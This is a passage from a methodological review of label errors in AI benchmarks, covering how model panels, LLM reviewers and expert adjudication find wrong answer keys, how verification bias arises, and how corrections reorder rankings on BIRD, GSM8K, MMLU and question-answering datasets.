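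About 18,300 items were not flagged, so the 3% amounts to some 550 doubtful items. There are about 710 among the flagged items, so the list misses roughly four in ten of all doubtful items.

The errors often came from how the benchmarks were built. Some builders had copied mistakes from older benchmarks, and others had used automatic rules to decide which reply was better. In one answer key, the preferred reply claims that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. The test flagged few items on the benchmarks with factual or mathematical answers, including 5 of about 1,300 in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K and 6 of 165 in GPQA Diamond.

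Smaller panels of models make the list less precise:

| Models in the panel | Mislabeled, among the 100 most suspicious items |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

These precision figures depend on GPT-5.4, which may share mistakes with the models whose answers raised the suspicion. Response patterns can also make a correctly labeled item look mislabeled, if weak models guess and strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel therefore treat the list as items to review, not as corrections.

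The share of flagged questions whose keys turn out to be wrong varies widely between audits. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged a cybersecurity question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. A language model then checked flagged questions against published sources and found the key wrong in 23.8% of those it checked. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46.

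### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also judge the labels directly. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* on four datasets whose labels record whether a text is consistent with a source, a task similar to deciding whether a sentence answers a question. They gave each example to four language models with four differently worded prompts and averaged the 16 probabilities. If the average disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing that label or the models' answer, then discussed their disagreements.

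| Dataset | Models disagree with the label | Label wrong, according to the researchers | Disagreements that were label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Each row covers a sample of 160 examples, so the error rates are rough. For BEGIN, the estimated lower limit on the error rate for the whole dataset is 15.8%. When the models were more than 95% confident in the opposite label, over two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so a reviewer with little time could start with those examples.

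Nahum and colleagues also had three crowd workers label 400 of the examples. The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.07, barely above chance. The four language models had a kappa of 0.52. The two researchers reached 0.49 before discussion and 0.85 after, but they judged only the disputed examples, which are presumably harder. On this evidence, language models were much more consistent than crowd workers and cost 100 to 1,000 times less per label. However, the workers had minimal qualifications and no special training, and they did better with experience. Models that agree with one another may also be making the same mistakes.

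Models also differ in how readily they call a label wrong. In the audit of chatbot preferences in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. At least two of three models from different companies agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. The reported number of errors can therefore change fivefold depending on which models review the labels and how many must agree.

Language models can make auditing a benchmark much less work for people, but experts still need to review the findings. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a program that uses language models to audit benchmarks of scientific tasks for AI agents. On one benchmark it matched 83.3% of the revisions that experts had made independently, and on another it found 12 defects that the builders later confirmed. Auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15. The program's confidence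 ratings are not calibrated.

Truong and colleagues asked the model o1 to classify the first 100 questions of GSM8K, giving it each question, its answer key and several systems' answers. About 30 were invalid, nearly all because the scoring program rejected correct answers. The reported precision of 98% can't be exact, because one false alarm among about 30 flagged questions would already lower it to 97%. The figure may be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly.

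### A fixed rule for judging again

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes a review procedure that builders of question-answering benchmarks could copy. The benchmark under review had 4,917 items, each in the form of a multiple-choice question with a word's dictionary meanings as the options. Other researchers had already corrected its labels once.

Eight variants of the language model GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the researchers flagged the 363 items on which at least six variants disagreed with the label. Three professional lexicographers then judged these items separately. Each saw the word in its context with all the possible meanings, and either chose one or marked the item unanswerable and gave a reason. They didn't know the original label or any model's answer.

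The researchers set the decision rule before applying it. If at least two of the three chose the same meaning, that meaning became the label, even if it differed from the old one. If at least two found the item unanswerable, or each of the three made a different choice, the item was dropped.

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| All three lexicographers agreed | 124 |
| Two of three agreed | 183 |
| Dropped as unanswerable | 27 |
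| Dropped because all three differed | 29 |
| Total reviewed | 363 |

Of the 307 items that stayed, 211 received a new label and 96 kept the old one. In one corrected item, companies bought stakes in auctioned oil fields, but the old label defined a field as cleared and usually enclosed land. In one dropped item, the writer wished that politicians were "mute", but the dictionary listed only a sense about deafness, so the item was equivalent to a question with no correct option.

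A fixed rule prevents the researchers from settling disputes to suit their results. They also published every lexicographer's choice and reasons, so anyone can trace a change or apply a different rule. Any later corrections will appear as a new version of the benchmark.

The procedure works unchanged for multiple-choice questions. For short-answer questions, reviewers would first have to answer the question themselves using reliable sources, then judge a shuffled list of the gold answers and the systems' answers. A two-of-three vote on exact wording would fail for the same reason majority voting fails on text spans. When a question has several correct answers, the rule should add an accepted answer to the key instead of replacing the old one.

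### What a review of flagged items misses

If a system helps decide which labels people review, the review can favor that system. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no questions, 100 of which have wrong labels. Systems P and R each correctly answer 850 of the 900 correctly labeled questions and 60 of the 100 mislabeled ones, and their errors are independent. Reviewers who never make mistakes check every question on which P disagrees with the answer key.

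| System | True accuracy | Score with the original key | Score after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 91.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% |
| R | 91.0% | 89.0% | 90.2% |

The reviewers correct the 60 labels on which P was right. On the other 40, P gave the same wrong answer as the key, so nobody checks them and P keeps the credit. R was right on only 36 of the 60 corrected labels, and it still loses points on 24 of the 40 uncorrected ones. P now leads by almost five points, even though every decision the reviewers made was correct.

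Medical researchers create the same problem if they retest only the patients on whom a new test and an older one disagree. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that researchers typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* cites it as an example of verification bias, which can arise when the truth is known only for an unrepresentative part of the cases.

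This may have affected both of the label reviews described above. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever their models agreed with it, and then scored the same models on the revised labels. GPT-4 rose from third place to first among nine systems, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth. DeBERTa-v3 may have fallen because it had learned the annotators' errors, but the review was also biased towards the language models, since it could only move labels towards their answers. GPT-4o, which was not among the reviewing models, improved almost as much as GPT-4, so this bias probably explains only part of the change, unless the two models share many errors.

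In the word-sense study, the review moved GPT-5.5 from last to first among three leading models. Its score rose from 91.8% to 95.6%, while Claude Fable 5 rose from 91.9% to 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 92.1% to 94.9%. The differences between the models after the review were not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5 came out after the labels were flagged and still gained 3.3 points, so the corrections were not tailored to GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 gained 0.5 points more than Claude Fable 5, which is larger than its final lead of 0.4 points.

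Reviewers can fix this when the aim is to rank a known set of systems. They can skip the questions that all the systems answered identically, since those can't affect the order, but they must check every question on which at least two systems differ. In the example, P and R would then correctly tie. The scores could still be wrong, and a new system would require another round of review.

The labels shown to reviewers can also influence their judgments. The crowd workers in Northcutt and colleagues' study saw the classifier's label next to the given one and spent about five seconds per image. On a sample of flagged images, they preferred the classifier's label 24.7% of the time. Experts who spent 67 seconds per image preferred it 17.7% of the time and more often rejected both labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts knew of a better label than the two shown. The crowd workers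 may also have accepted a plausible suggestion because they were hurrying.

The lexicographers saw a subtler cue on their screen, which highlighted the meanings that earlier annotators or the models had considered plausible, without showing the source of each highlight. They were told that a highlight was not a hint, but nobody measured whether the highlights affected their choices. In *HEART-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about the decisions of fictional characters, three experts answered 176 questions without seeing the key. All three chose the key's answer on 157, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert then compared the key's answer with the alternatives on those 19 and upheld the key every time. This check was not blind, so it is weaker evidence than the first three experts' answers.

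To estimate how many errors remain, someone has to judge a random sample of the items that nobody flagged. If a share *f* of the items was flagged, and the error rates are *e*<sub>1</sub> among flagged items and *e*<sub>0</sub> in the random sample, the overall error rate is

$$e = f e_1 + (1-f)\,e_0$$

Northcutt and colleagues had experts check unflagged ImageNet images, and 16% of them had a label problem. Because 89% of all images were unflagged, this raised the estimate for the whole test set from 6% to about 20%. Most of the additional problems were images that fitted both of the labels offered or neither. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly belonged under the other label. These make up 2.8% of the whole test set, about as many as the 2.9% that the flagging had found, so clear errors come to about 6%. That is below the 9% at which ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50, but nobody knows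 whether the networks would rank the same way on the images the flagging missed.

Analyzing the systems' answers cannot replace this sample. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 items on which every language model gave the same answer, because such items give no information about ability. If every model repeats a mistake in the answer key, the item looks like an easy question. The word-sense researchers had five model families that were not used for flagging check the 4,554 unreviewed items. All five rejected the label on only 16, but the researchers note that models can share blind spots and that only a random sample judged by lexicographers would give an actual error rate.

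Checking a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, two rounds of review by language models agreed on 1,400 tasks. People then judged 90 of these without seeing the models' labels and found two errors. Both were among 25 tasks sampled from a group of 149, which gives an estimate of about 12 wrong labels, or 0.85% of the 1,400. The paper rightly does not call this an upper limit. The other 65 sampled tasks contained no errors, but even if they were a simple random sample of the remaining 1,251, that result would be consistent with up to 4.5% of those labels being wrong, or about 56 tasks.

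As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the error rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of the unflagged labels are wrong therefore takes a sample of about 300 with no errors. Checking these would have nearly doubled the lexicographers' work in the word-sense study. Mixing them in with the flagged items would also have kept the lexicographers from assuming that every label was suspect.

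## How far do rankings move when wrong answers are corrected?

On BIRD, a benchmark in which systems answer questions by writing database queries in SQL, correcting a sample of the answer key reversed the order of more than a third of the pairs of systems. Each item has a question in English, a database, often a hint about what the terms mean, and a gold query. The scoring program runs the system's query and the gold query on the same database and gives the system a point if the results match, so a mistake in the gold query can put a wrong answer in the key.

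For example, one question asks what percentage of the cards without power in a card game are in French. The database has 31,053 such cards, and 14,892 of them have a French version, so the answer is 48%. The gold query returns 13% because it counts each card once for every language it appears in, so a system that answers 48% gets no credit.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 52.8% of 498 questions from BIRD and 62.8% of 121 questions from a harder benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. A program built on the language model o3 flagged suspicious items, two of the four researchers checked each one separately, and all four discussed the disagreements. They also searched other questions about the same databases for the same faults.

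These rates include faults other than wrong answers. In BIRD, 30% of the faulty items had an ambiguous question or an unclear output format. Some gold queries were also wrong but happened to return the right result on the database, so they didn't lower any system's score.

### Sixteen systems on 100 corrected questions

Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set of 1,534 and corrected the 48 in which they found errors. They then ran 16 systems on the original and the corrected questions. The table shows eight of these systems, with ranks in parentheses. The last column gives the scores with only the gold queries corrected and the questions and hints unchanged.

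| System | Original | Fully corrected | Only gold queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 71% (7) | 69% (13) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 69% (11) | 71% (7) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 68% (13) | 75% (3) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 81% (1) | 75% (3) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 81% (1) | 80% (1) |
| DTS-SQL | 60% (9) | 56% (15) | 58% (15) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 75% (5) | 70% (10) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 52% (16) | 58% (15) |

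After the full correction, MAC-SQL rose nine places, and GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each fell nine. Leaving out ties, 42 of 109 pairs of systems swapped order. With the original key, the ranking on the 100 questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represents the full set fairly well. Within the sample, the correlation between the original and fully corrected rankings was only 0.32.

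Rankings can change a lot in a sample of 100 questions, because each question is worth one percentage point. Eight of the 16 systems originally scored between 58% and 62%, so a few points could move a system several places. On average, the corrections changed a system's result from wrong to right on 16.4 questions and from right to wrong on 8.0.

Luck explains some of the movement. If every system had the same chance of gaining or losing a point on each corrected question, the changes in score would have a standard deviation of just under 5 points across systems, and the original and corrected rankings would still have a correlation of about 0.7. The actual standard deviation was 7.9 points, and luck alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times. The original scores had a standard deviation of only 5.0 points, so the changes varied more between systems than the original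 scores did.

Some of the individual changes are also too large to be chance. CHESS was 11 points behind Contextual-SQL on the original questions and 10 points ahead on the corrected ones. But the top five systems after correction are within six points of each other, so the sample doesn't show which is best.

The two systems that led the original ranking both lost points, while the average system gained eight points. This is partly a selection effect. A system reaches the top of a flawed ranking partly because the errors favor it, so it is likely to drop when they are corrected.

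### Correcting the key or rewriting the question

Besides correcting 41 gold queries, Jin and Zhu reworded 19 questions, changed the hints for 17 and added records to the databases for six. A system that gains a point on a reworded question may have understood the original as well as its rivals but guessed the intended reading less often.

When the researchers corrected only the gold queries (last column of the table), the new ranking had a correlation of 0.39 with the original one, hardly higher than the 0.32 after the full correction. Wrong queries alone are therefore enough to reorder the systems. CHESS comes first in both corrected rankings.

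GSR, by contrast, fell because of the changes to the questions and hints. It ranked third when only the gold queries changed and thirteenth after the full correction. The two corrected rankings have a correlation of only 0.59, although the same group of researchers made both.

Jin and Zhu also tried a version in which their program wrote the corrected queries, and its ranking was closer to the fully corrected one, with a correlation of 0.73. They explain that the program wrote its queries as if someone had already repaired the question and hints, while the human corrections followed the original wording, mistakes included. So when a question is faulty, there may be two reasonable ways to correct its key, and the choice affects which system ranks higher. Adding records to the databases made little difference, as the rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.95.

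A smaller part of the movement did not come from the corrections. On the corrected questions, CHESS gained 26 points and lost four, a net gain of 22, but its score rose by only 19. It must have lost three points on questions that had no errors, probably because it wrote different queries when it ran again.

### Which systems gained

CHESS mostly gained points on questions it had already answered correctly. On 12 questions, correcting only the gold query changed its mark from wrong to right, and on 11 of these CHESS's original query matched the corrected one. On five of the 12, the annotator had left out the keyword DISTINCT, which stops a query from counting the same thing twice.

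SFT CodeS-15B lost points on two of those five questions because it had left out DISTINCT, as the annotator had. Each of these corrections changed the gap between the two systems by two points, the most a single question can change it.

Fine-tuning may explain why some systems share the annotators' mistakes. Four of the 16 systems use models that their builders fine-tuned to write queries, and Jin and Zhu note that researchers use BIRD's training set for such fine-tuning. If that set contains the same kinds of mistakes as the development set, these systems will have learned them. The four gained an average of 2 points from the full correction, compared with about 10 for the other 12. Contextual-SQL, which lost 2 points, doesn't use a fine-tuned model to write queries. But it chooses among candidate queries with a model called "ctx-bird-reward", and the name suggests that its builders trained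 that model on BIRD.

The difference has other possible explanations. Two of the four fine-tuned systems use fairly small models, which may have correctly answered fewer of the questions whose keys were wrong. The review may also be biased, because the program that flagged errors runs on an OpenAI model and 10 of the other 12 systems run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. As the previous section described, a reviewing model can shift the key towards its own answers. But people made the final decisions, and Alpha-SQL, which runs on an unmodified model from another company, gained 13 points.

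### Can a leaderboard with a 37% error rate separate its top systems?

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of BIRD, examines how far apart two systems' scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. Four language models each wrote a query for every question, and a statistical model then combined the evidence that the gold query was wrong. It estimated the reliability of each signal from how often that signal agreed with the others, much as Dawid-Skene does with workers.

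SALUS flagged 37.2% of the questions in the version of the development set that BIRD's builders released in November 2025. On 200 questions that people had checked by hand, it caught 86% of the errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound questions. If *e* is the true error rate, the flagged share should be

$$0.86\,e + 0.09\,(1-e) = 0.372$$

which gives an *e* of about 37%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%.

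Other audits of BIRD's development set report very different error rates. According to Zhou and colleagues, one found errors in 6.9% of the questions and another in 50.1%. The audits defined errors differently and used different methods to find them, so error rates are hard to compare between studies, even when the questions are the same.

Zhou and colleagues then calculate how much the gap between two systems could change if someone corrected all of the roughly 564 faulty questions. Correcting one question changes the gap by at most 2/1,534. If every correction changed it by that much, in a random direction, the standard deviation of the total change would be

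$$\frac{2\sqrt{564}}{1534} \approx 3.1\%$$

Multiplying by 1.645, the value for one-sided 95% confidence, gives 5.09 points. Systems closer than that would be indistinguishable. On the development set, the top-ranked system leads each of the next 20 by less than this margin.

Zhou and colleagues point out that this threshold is a worst case, and Jin and Zhu's results suggest a smaller one. In their sample, a system gained a point on about a third of the corrected questions and lost one on about a sixth. If two systems changed independently at these rates, the threshold would be about 2.5 points. Since the leading systems on BIRD are one to three points apart, many would still be indistinguishable.

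However, both calculations assume that corrections are equally likely to help either system. That assumption failed in Jin and Zhu's sample, where corrections raised one system's score by 19 points and lowered another's by 4. When errors favor one kind of system, adding more questions doesn't average out their effect on the gap. Even if a fine-tuned system and a general one are more than 5 points apart, the benchmark may rank them in the wrong order.

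### Does the hidden test set share the errors?

BIRD's official ranking uses a test set whose gold queries are secret, so nobody outside the project can audit them. Zhou and colleagues look for indirect evidence of errors by comparing the test ranking with the development ranking. Among the 30 best systems on the test set, the two rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.664. By their calculation, tau would be about 0.41 if the test set were clean, because systems that were nearly tied on the flawed development set should often change order. They suggest that tau is higher because both sets contain the same kinds of errors, which benefit the same systems.

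The calculation doesn't support this conclusion, because it would make the two values of tau differ even with a clean test set. For each pair of systems, Zhou and colleagues calculate the probability that the development set ranks them correctly. A pair counts for less the closer that probability is to 50%, and it is positive if the two rankings agree and negative if they disagree.

If the development set has a 75% chance of ordering each of 100 pairs correctly, a clean test set would agree with it on 75 pairs and disagree on 25, for a tau of 0.5. The calculation adds 0.5 for each agreement and subtracts 0.5 for each disagreement, so its "expected" tau is (37.5 − 12.5)/100, or 0.25. That is half the actual tau, even though the test set has no errors. The expected value for BIRD should therefore be higher than 0.41, though the published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

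A simpler explanation for the high tau is also possible. Small real differences between systems persist, so a system that is truly a point better than another will tend to lead on both sets. Zhou and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that their model may overestimate the uncertainty in the development ranking. If the uncertainty were smaller, as in the calculation based on Jin and Zhu's results, nearly tied pairs would contribute more to the expected tau and raise it further.

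Still, the test set plausibly shares the errors, since it belongs to the same benchmark. A more direct check would compare the test ranking with the development ranking before and after correction. If the test labels were clean, the test ranking should be closer to the corrected development ranking.

### School mathematics

A much-repeated example of a ranking reversal comes from the GSM8K benchmark. According to Truong and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after researchers revised the benchmark. They mention this in their introduction without giving the scores or the number of models, so it isn't clear how much the models' accuracy changed.

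Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) made the revision in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They gave samples of 15 older benchmarks to several leading language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They replaced wrong answers in the key and dropped faulty questions. Here are their results for five of the benchmarks, the last three of which test reading comprehension.

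| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Dropped | Answer replaced | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 9% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 10% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 66 | 6 | 29% |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 86 | 4 | 36% |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 | 19% |

Most of the faults were in the questions. One GSM8K problem begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". In the reading benchmarks, many questions were so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. Others made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker wrote by changing "is" to "isn't" in a sensible question.

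Reports of GSM8K's error rate are inconsistent. Vendrow and colleagues give it as 5% in their text, but their table shows 27 faulty questions out of 300, which is 9%. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work by Truong and colleagues also gives 5%, but it counts 88 flawed questions, which is nearly 9% of the 997 that Truong and colleagues used.

Faulty questions can put a very good model near the bottom of a ranking if the other models are close together. Suppose one model answers all 909 sound questions correctly but never matches the answer key on the 88 faulty ones. It scores 91.2%. A second model answers 98% of the sound questions correctly, matches the key on 53 of the faulty ones, and scores 94.7%. When the reviewers drop the faulty questions, the first model scores 100% and the second 98%.

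The leading models seem to match many of the faulty answer keys. They scored around 95% on GSM8K, but could have scored at most 91% if they had missed all of the 9% of questions that are faulty. Some may have seen the answers during training, but a contradictory problem can also have an obvious intended reading, and a model that takes the wording literally is marked wrong.

If the revision only dropped these 88 questions, DeepSeek-R1 can have overtaken only models that were less than 8.8 points ahead of it. Its jump from third-lowest to second therefore shows that the models' scores were close together, not that the original scores were very inaccurate. Part of the jump may also come from a change to the scoring program, which rejected correct answers to many questions because of the answers' format (see the previous section). Vendrow and colleagues' review covered only faulty questions and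 wrong answer keys, so a change in scoring would be a separate cause.

They inspected a question whenever any model missed it, so the choice of labels to review did not depend on a single model's errors. This avoids one of the biases described earlier. The method still misses faulty questions on which every model agrees with the key, so the error rates are lower limits.

### Examination questions

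In the most thorough review of MMLU, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 questions, a random 100 from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. For each question, an expert decided, in order, whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option. Where possible, the experts also found the question's original source.

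More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. Because the sample has the same number of questions from each subject, whatever its size, the estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.49%. To measure agreement, three annotators judged the same questions in five subjects. Cohen's kappa for whether a question had an error ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

The errors are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, and 33 of them had the wrong answer in the key. The reviewers suspect that these mistakes arose when a program converted the textbook's questions into the benchmark's format.

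Gema and colleagues scored ten models on only the sound questions, without replacing any answers, and compared their ranks with those on all the questions. Their main example is Llama 3.1 405B, which went from 16th to first in virology. This overstates the change, because the original ranks come from a leaderboard of at least 56 models and the new ranks include only ten. Among those ten, Llama 3.1 405B was originally eighth.

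The new virology scores are also very close. Only 43 sound questions remain, so each is worth 2.3 points, and the ten models' scores range from 86% to 93%, or 37 to 40 correct answers. Llama 3.1 405B ties for first with three other models. These differences are too small to tell the ten models apart or to conclude that Llama 3.1 405B is the best.

Removing faulty questions can't explain some of the other changes. In human sexuality, the score of one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 37% to 94%. Removing faulty questions could raise the score that much only if at least 61% of the questions were faulty, and even virology, the worst subject, had only 57%. GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% in human sexuality, which would require an even larger share. The original scores came from HELM, a public leaderboard, so the two sets of scores probably differ in how the models were run or how a program read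 their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in human sexuality and professional law both before and after.

Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones. They see this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the answer key. That suspicion is reasonable when the key is wrong, but many faulty questions are merely unclear or assume without saying so that American law applies, and a model with broad knowledge can often guess the intended answer.

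Questions written by specialists can have just as many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the very difficult problems in FrontierMath, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. In Tier 4, the hardest part, the builders corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If each of those errors had made the correct answer count as wrong, a system that solved every problem would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4.

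### What makes the difference between large and small movements

The table puts these reviews beside two from earlier sections, the word-sense benchmark and ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Who decided | Items changed or dropped | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, 100 questions | Researchers and a program, revising until they agreed | 48% | Moves of up to nine places among 16 systems |
| MMLU virology | Experts following fixed steps | 57% | Eighth of ten to joint first for one model |
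| GSM8K | Researchers, on questions that any model missed | 9% | Third-lowest to second for one model |
| Word senses | Two of three lexicographers | 5.4% | Last to first of three, no significant differences |
| ImageNet | Majority of five crowd workers | 2.9% | Hardly any change over the whole test set |

The share of items that change limits how far rankings can move. If a review replaces the answers to 3% of the questions, it can't reverse the order of two systems that were more than 6 points apart. If it drops those questions instead, the limit is 3 points. Correcting the labels on 2.9% of ImageNet's images could do little to change a ranking of 34 models, from small, old networks to large, new ones.

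Corrections usually change the gap between models far less than they could. In the word-sense study, they could have shifted the gap between two models by almost 10 points, but the largest shift was 1.0 point. This still moved the last model to first place, because the three models had originally been within 0.3 points of each other. The TREC-8 ranking, by contrast, was stable despite its disputed labels because the scores of its 41 runs were widely spread.

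On BIRD, the largest shift between two systems was 23 points out of a possible 96, about a quarter of the limit, compared with a tenth in the word-sense study. The three word-sense models were all general language models of similar strength and presumably reacted to the wrong labels in similar ways. The BIRD systems included both fine-tuned and general models, and some repeated the annotators' mistakes while others didn't. Wrong labels therefore affect a benchmark that compares different kinds of systems more than you would expect from its error rate alone.

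The number of places a system moves is a poor measure of the effect of corrections, because it depends on how many systems are ranked. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, reports an earlier comparison of five systems on BIRD. The largest relative gain in score was 31%, the same as in the later study, but no system moved more than three places, out of a possible four.

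A corrected benchmark may also need further correction. BIRD's builders released their own revision in November 2025, but it left uncorrected 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found in a random sample. The builders of Spider 2.0-Snow rewrote 71 of the 121 questions that Jin and Zhu later audited. The rewrites lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors in six questions. One rewritten question asks for the percentage of motorcyclists killed in collisions but defines it as deaths divided by collisions, which could exceed 100%.

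## What do automatically produced labels do to training and to comparisons?

Training a question-answering system takes far more labeled examples than testing one, and few builders can pay people to label them all. Distant supervision uses a rule instead of human annotators. The builder starts with questions that have known, short answers, such as place names. A search program collects passages for each question, and a second program marks each passage as correct if it contains the answer string and wrong if it doesn't.

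The rule accepts some passages that contain the answer string but don't answer the question. Abad and Moschitti (2016), in *Taking the best from the Crowd*, give an example from the TREC questions of 2002 and 2003. The question is where Hans Christian Andersen was born, and the answer string is "Denmark". One passage reports only that his fairy tales came out in Denmark between 1835 and 1873, but the rule marks it as correct.

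The rule also rejects correct passages that use other words. A sentence stating that Andersen was born in Odense answers the question, but it doesn't contain "Denmark". Builders can add alternative names to the answer, but each added name can also match irrelevant passages.

### Training on 94 questions or on 1,229

TrecQA, also called QASent, is a dataset for answer sentence selection based on the TREC question-answering tracks. It lets researchers compare human and automatic training labels. People judged the sentences for the test questions and for 94 of the training questions. A program labeled the sentences in a larger training set of 1,229 questions with NIST's answer patterns, the same kind that misjudged whole classes of answers in TREC-8.

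*aNMM* (Yang, Ai and colleagues, 2016) reports that 7.4% of the 4,718 sentences in the small set are labeled correct, compared with 12.0% of the 53,417 in the large one. If the true share were 7.4% in both sets, about 3,950 sentences in the large set would be answers. The program marked about 6,400 as correct, so at least 2,450 of those labels, or 38%, would be false. This is a rough guess, because the two sets contain different questions.

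Yang, Ai and colleagues trained several versions of their neural network, aNMM, on each set. They compared these with two older networks by having every system rank the sentences for the same 100 test questions.

| System | MAP, 94 questions with human labels | MAP, 1,229 questions with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| aNMM-1 | 0.7334 | 0.7385 |
| aNMM-2 (one more layer) | 0.7191 | 0.7407 |
| aNMM with fixed word weights | 0.6624 | 0.7225 |
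| Convolutional network, 2015 | 0.6258 | 0.6709 |
| Convolutional network, 2014 | 0.5476 | 0.5693 |

Every system scored higher after training on the automatic labels, and the ranking of the systems barely changed. By mean average precision, one of the ten pairs of systems swapped places, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.8. Those two systems ended up 0.0022 apart, which on 100 questions equals a change of 0.22 in the average precision of a single question. By mean reciprocal rank, no pair swapped.

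The researchers also combined the networks with simpler features, such as word overlap or a search engine's score. In these combined models, switching from human to automatic training labels moved aNMM-2 ahead of the 2015 network by MAP but behind it by MRR. Since the swaps went in opposite directions, they are probably due to chance.

The larger set has 13 times as many questions, and the extra examples may have made up for the worse labels, so these results don't show that automatic labels are as good as human ones. Older systems did not benefit in the same way. The first experiments on this dataset, in 2007, used a stricter labeling rule that required a sentence to match the answer pattern and share at least three content words with the question. Even so, adding the automatically labeled questions lowered the best system's MAP from 0.603 to 0.566. Two versions of an older method fell from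 0.435 to 0.283 and from 0.427 to 0.381. Both had scored slightly above a method that needs no training (0.419), and both ended up below it.

Abad and Moschitti separated the effect of label quality from that of quantity by labelling the same passages in two ways. They used 527 TREC questions and the first 20 passages that a search engine returned for each. Five crowd workers judged every passage, and a program labelled each one by matching the answer string. The researchers then trained the same ranking method on each set of labels.

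| Training labels | MRR | Questions with a correct passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None (search engine's own order) | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Automatic | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| Majority of five workers | 57.8% | 42.9% |

Training on the 52,700 human judgments raised MRR by only a third of a point over training on the free labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. Abad and Moschitti give three reasons. The crowd's labels were noisy too, as all five workers agreed on only 52% of the passages. The string-matching rule missed few correct passages. Most passages were plainly wrong, so the ones the rule falsely accepted were a small share of the total.

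The paper contradicts itself about the test labels. According to its description of the dataset, an expert corrected the labels for passages on which workers disagreed, and all tests used the corrected labels. According to a footnote to the results, the test labels were majority votes. If the footnote is right, the system trained on majority votes had an advantage, because the same workers supplied its training and test labels, yet the system trained on automatic labels still scored within a third of a point of it.

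Wrong training labels can do surprisingly little damage, even in large numbers. In *Automatically Extracting High-Quality Negative Examples for Answer Selection in Question Answering*, Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2017) assumed that a document usually answers a question only once. For each sentence labeled correct, they took other sentences from its source document that shared words with the question and labeled them wrong. One question asks who wrote *The Iron Lady*, a biography of Margaret Thatcher. The correct sentence comes from a book review, and a later sentence in that review names the author, Hugo Young, without mentioning that he wrote the book. Distant supervision would label this later sentence correct, while their method labels it wrong.

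Adding the five best-matching sentences per answer as wrong answers raised the 2015 network's MAP from 0.754 to 0.761. That is just above the 95% interval of 0.750 to 0.760 from five runs with randomly chosen sentences from the same documents. Adding the same sentences labeled as correct put up to 32,000 mostly false labels beside the original 6,403, but lowered MAP only to 0.712. One possible reason is that the false answers all shared words with the question, so they taught the network to look for shared words, which is a fairly good strategy on this dataset.

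### Two versions of the same test set

Researchers have also published scores on two versions of the TrecQA test set without always stating which one they used. Lai, Bui and Li (2018) explain in *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Answer Selection* that the raw version has 100 test questions and the clean version has 68, because its makers removed the questions whose candidate sentences were all correct or all wrong. Both versions use the same training set.

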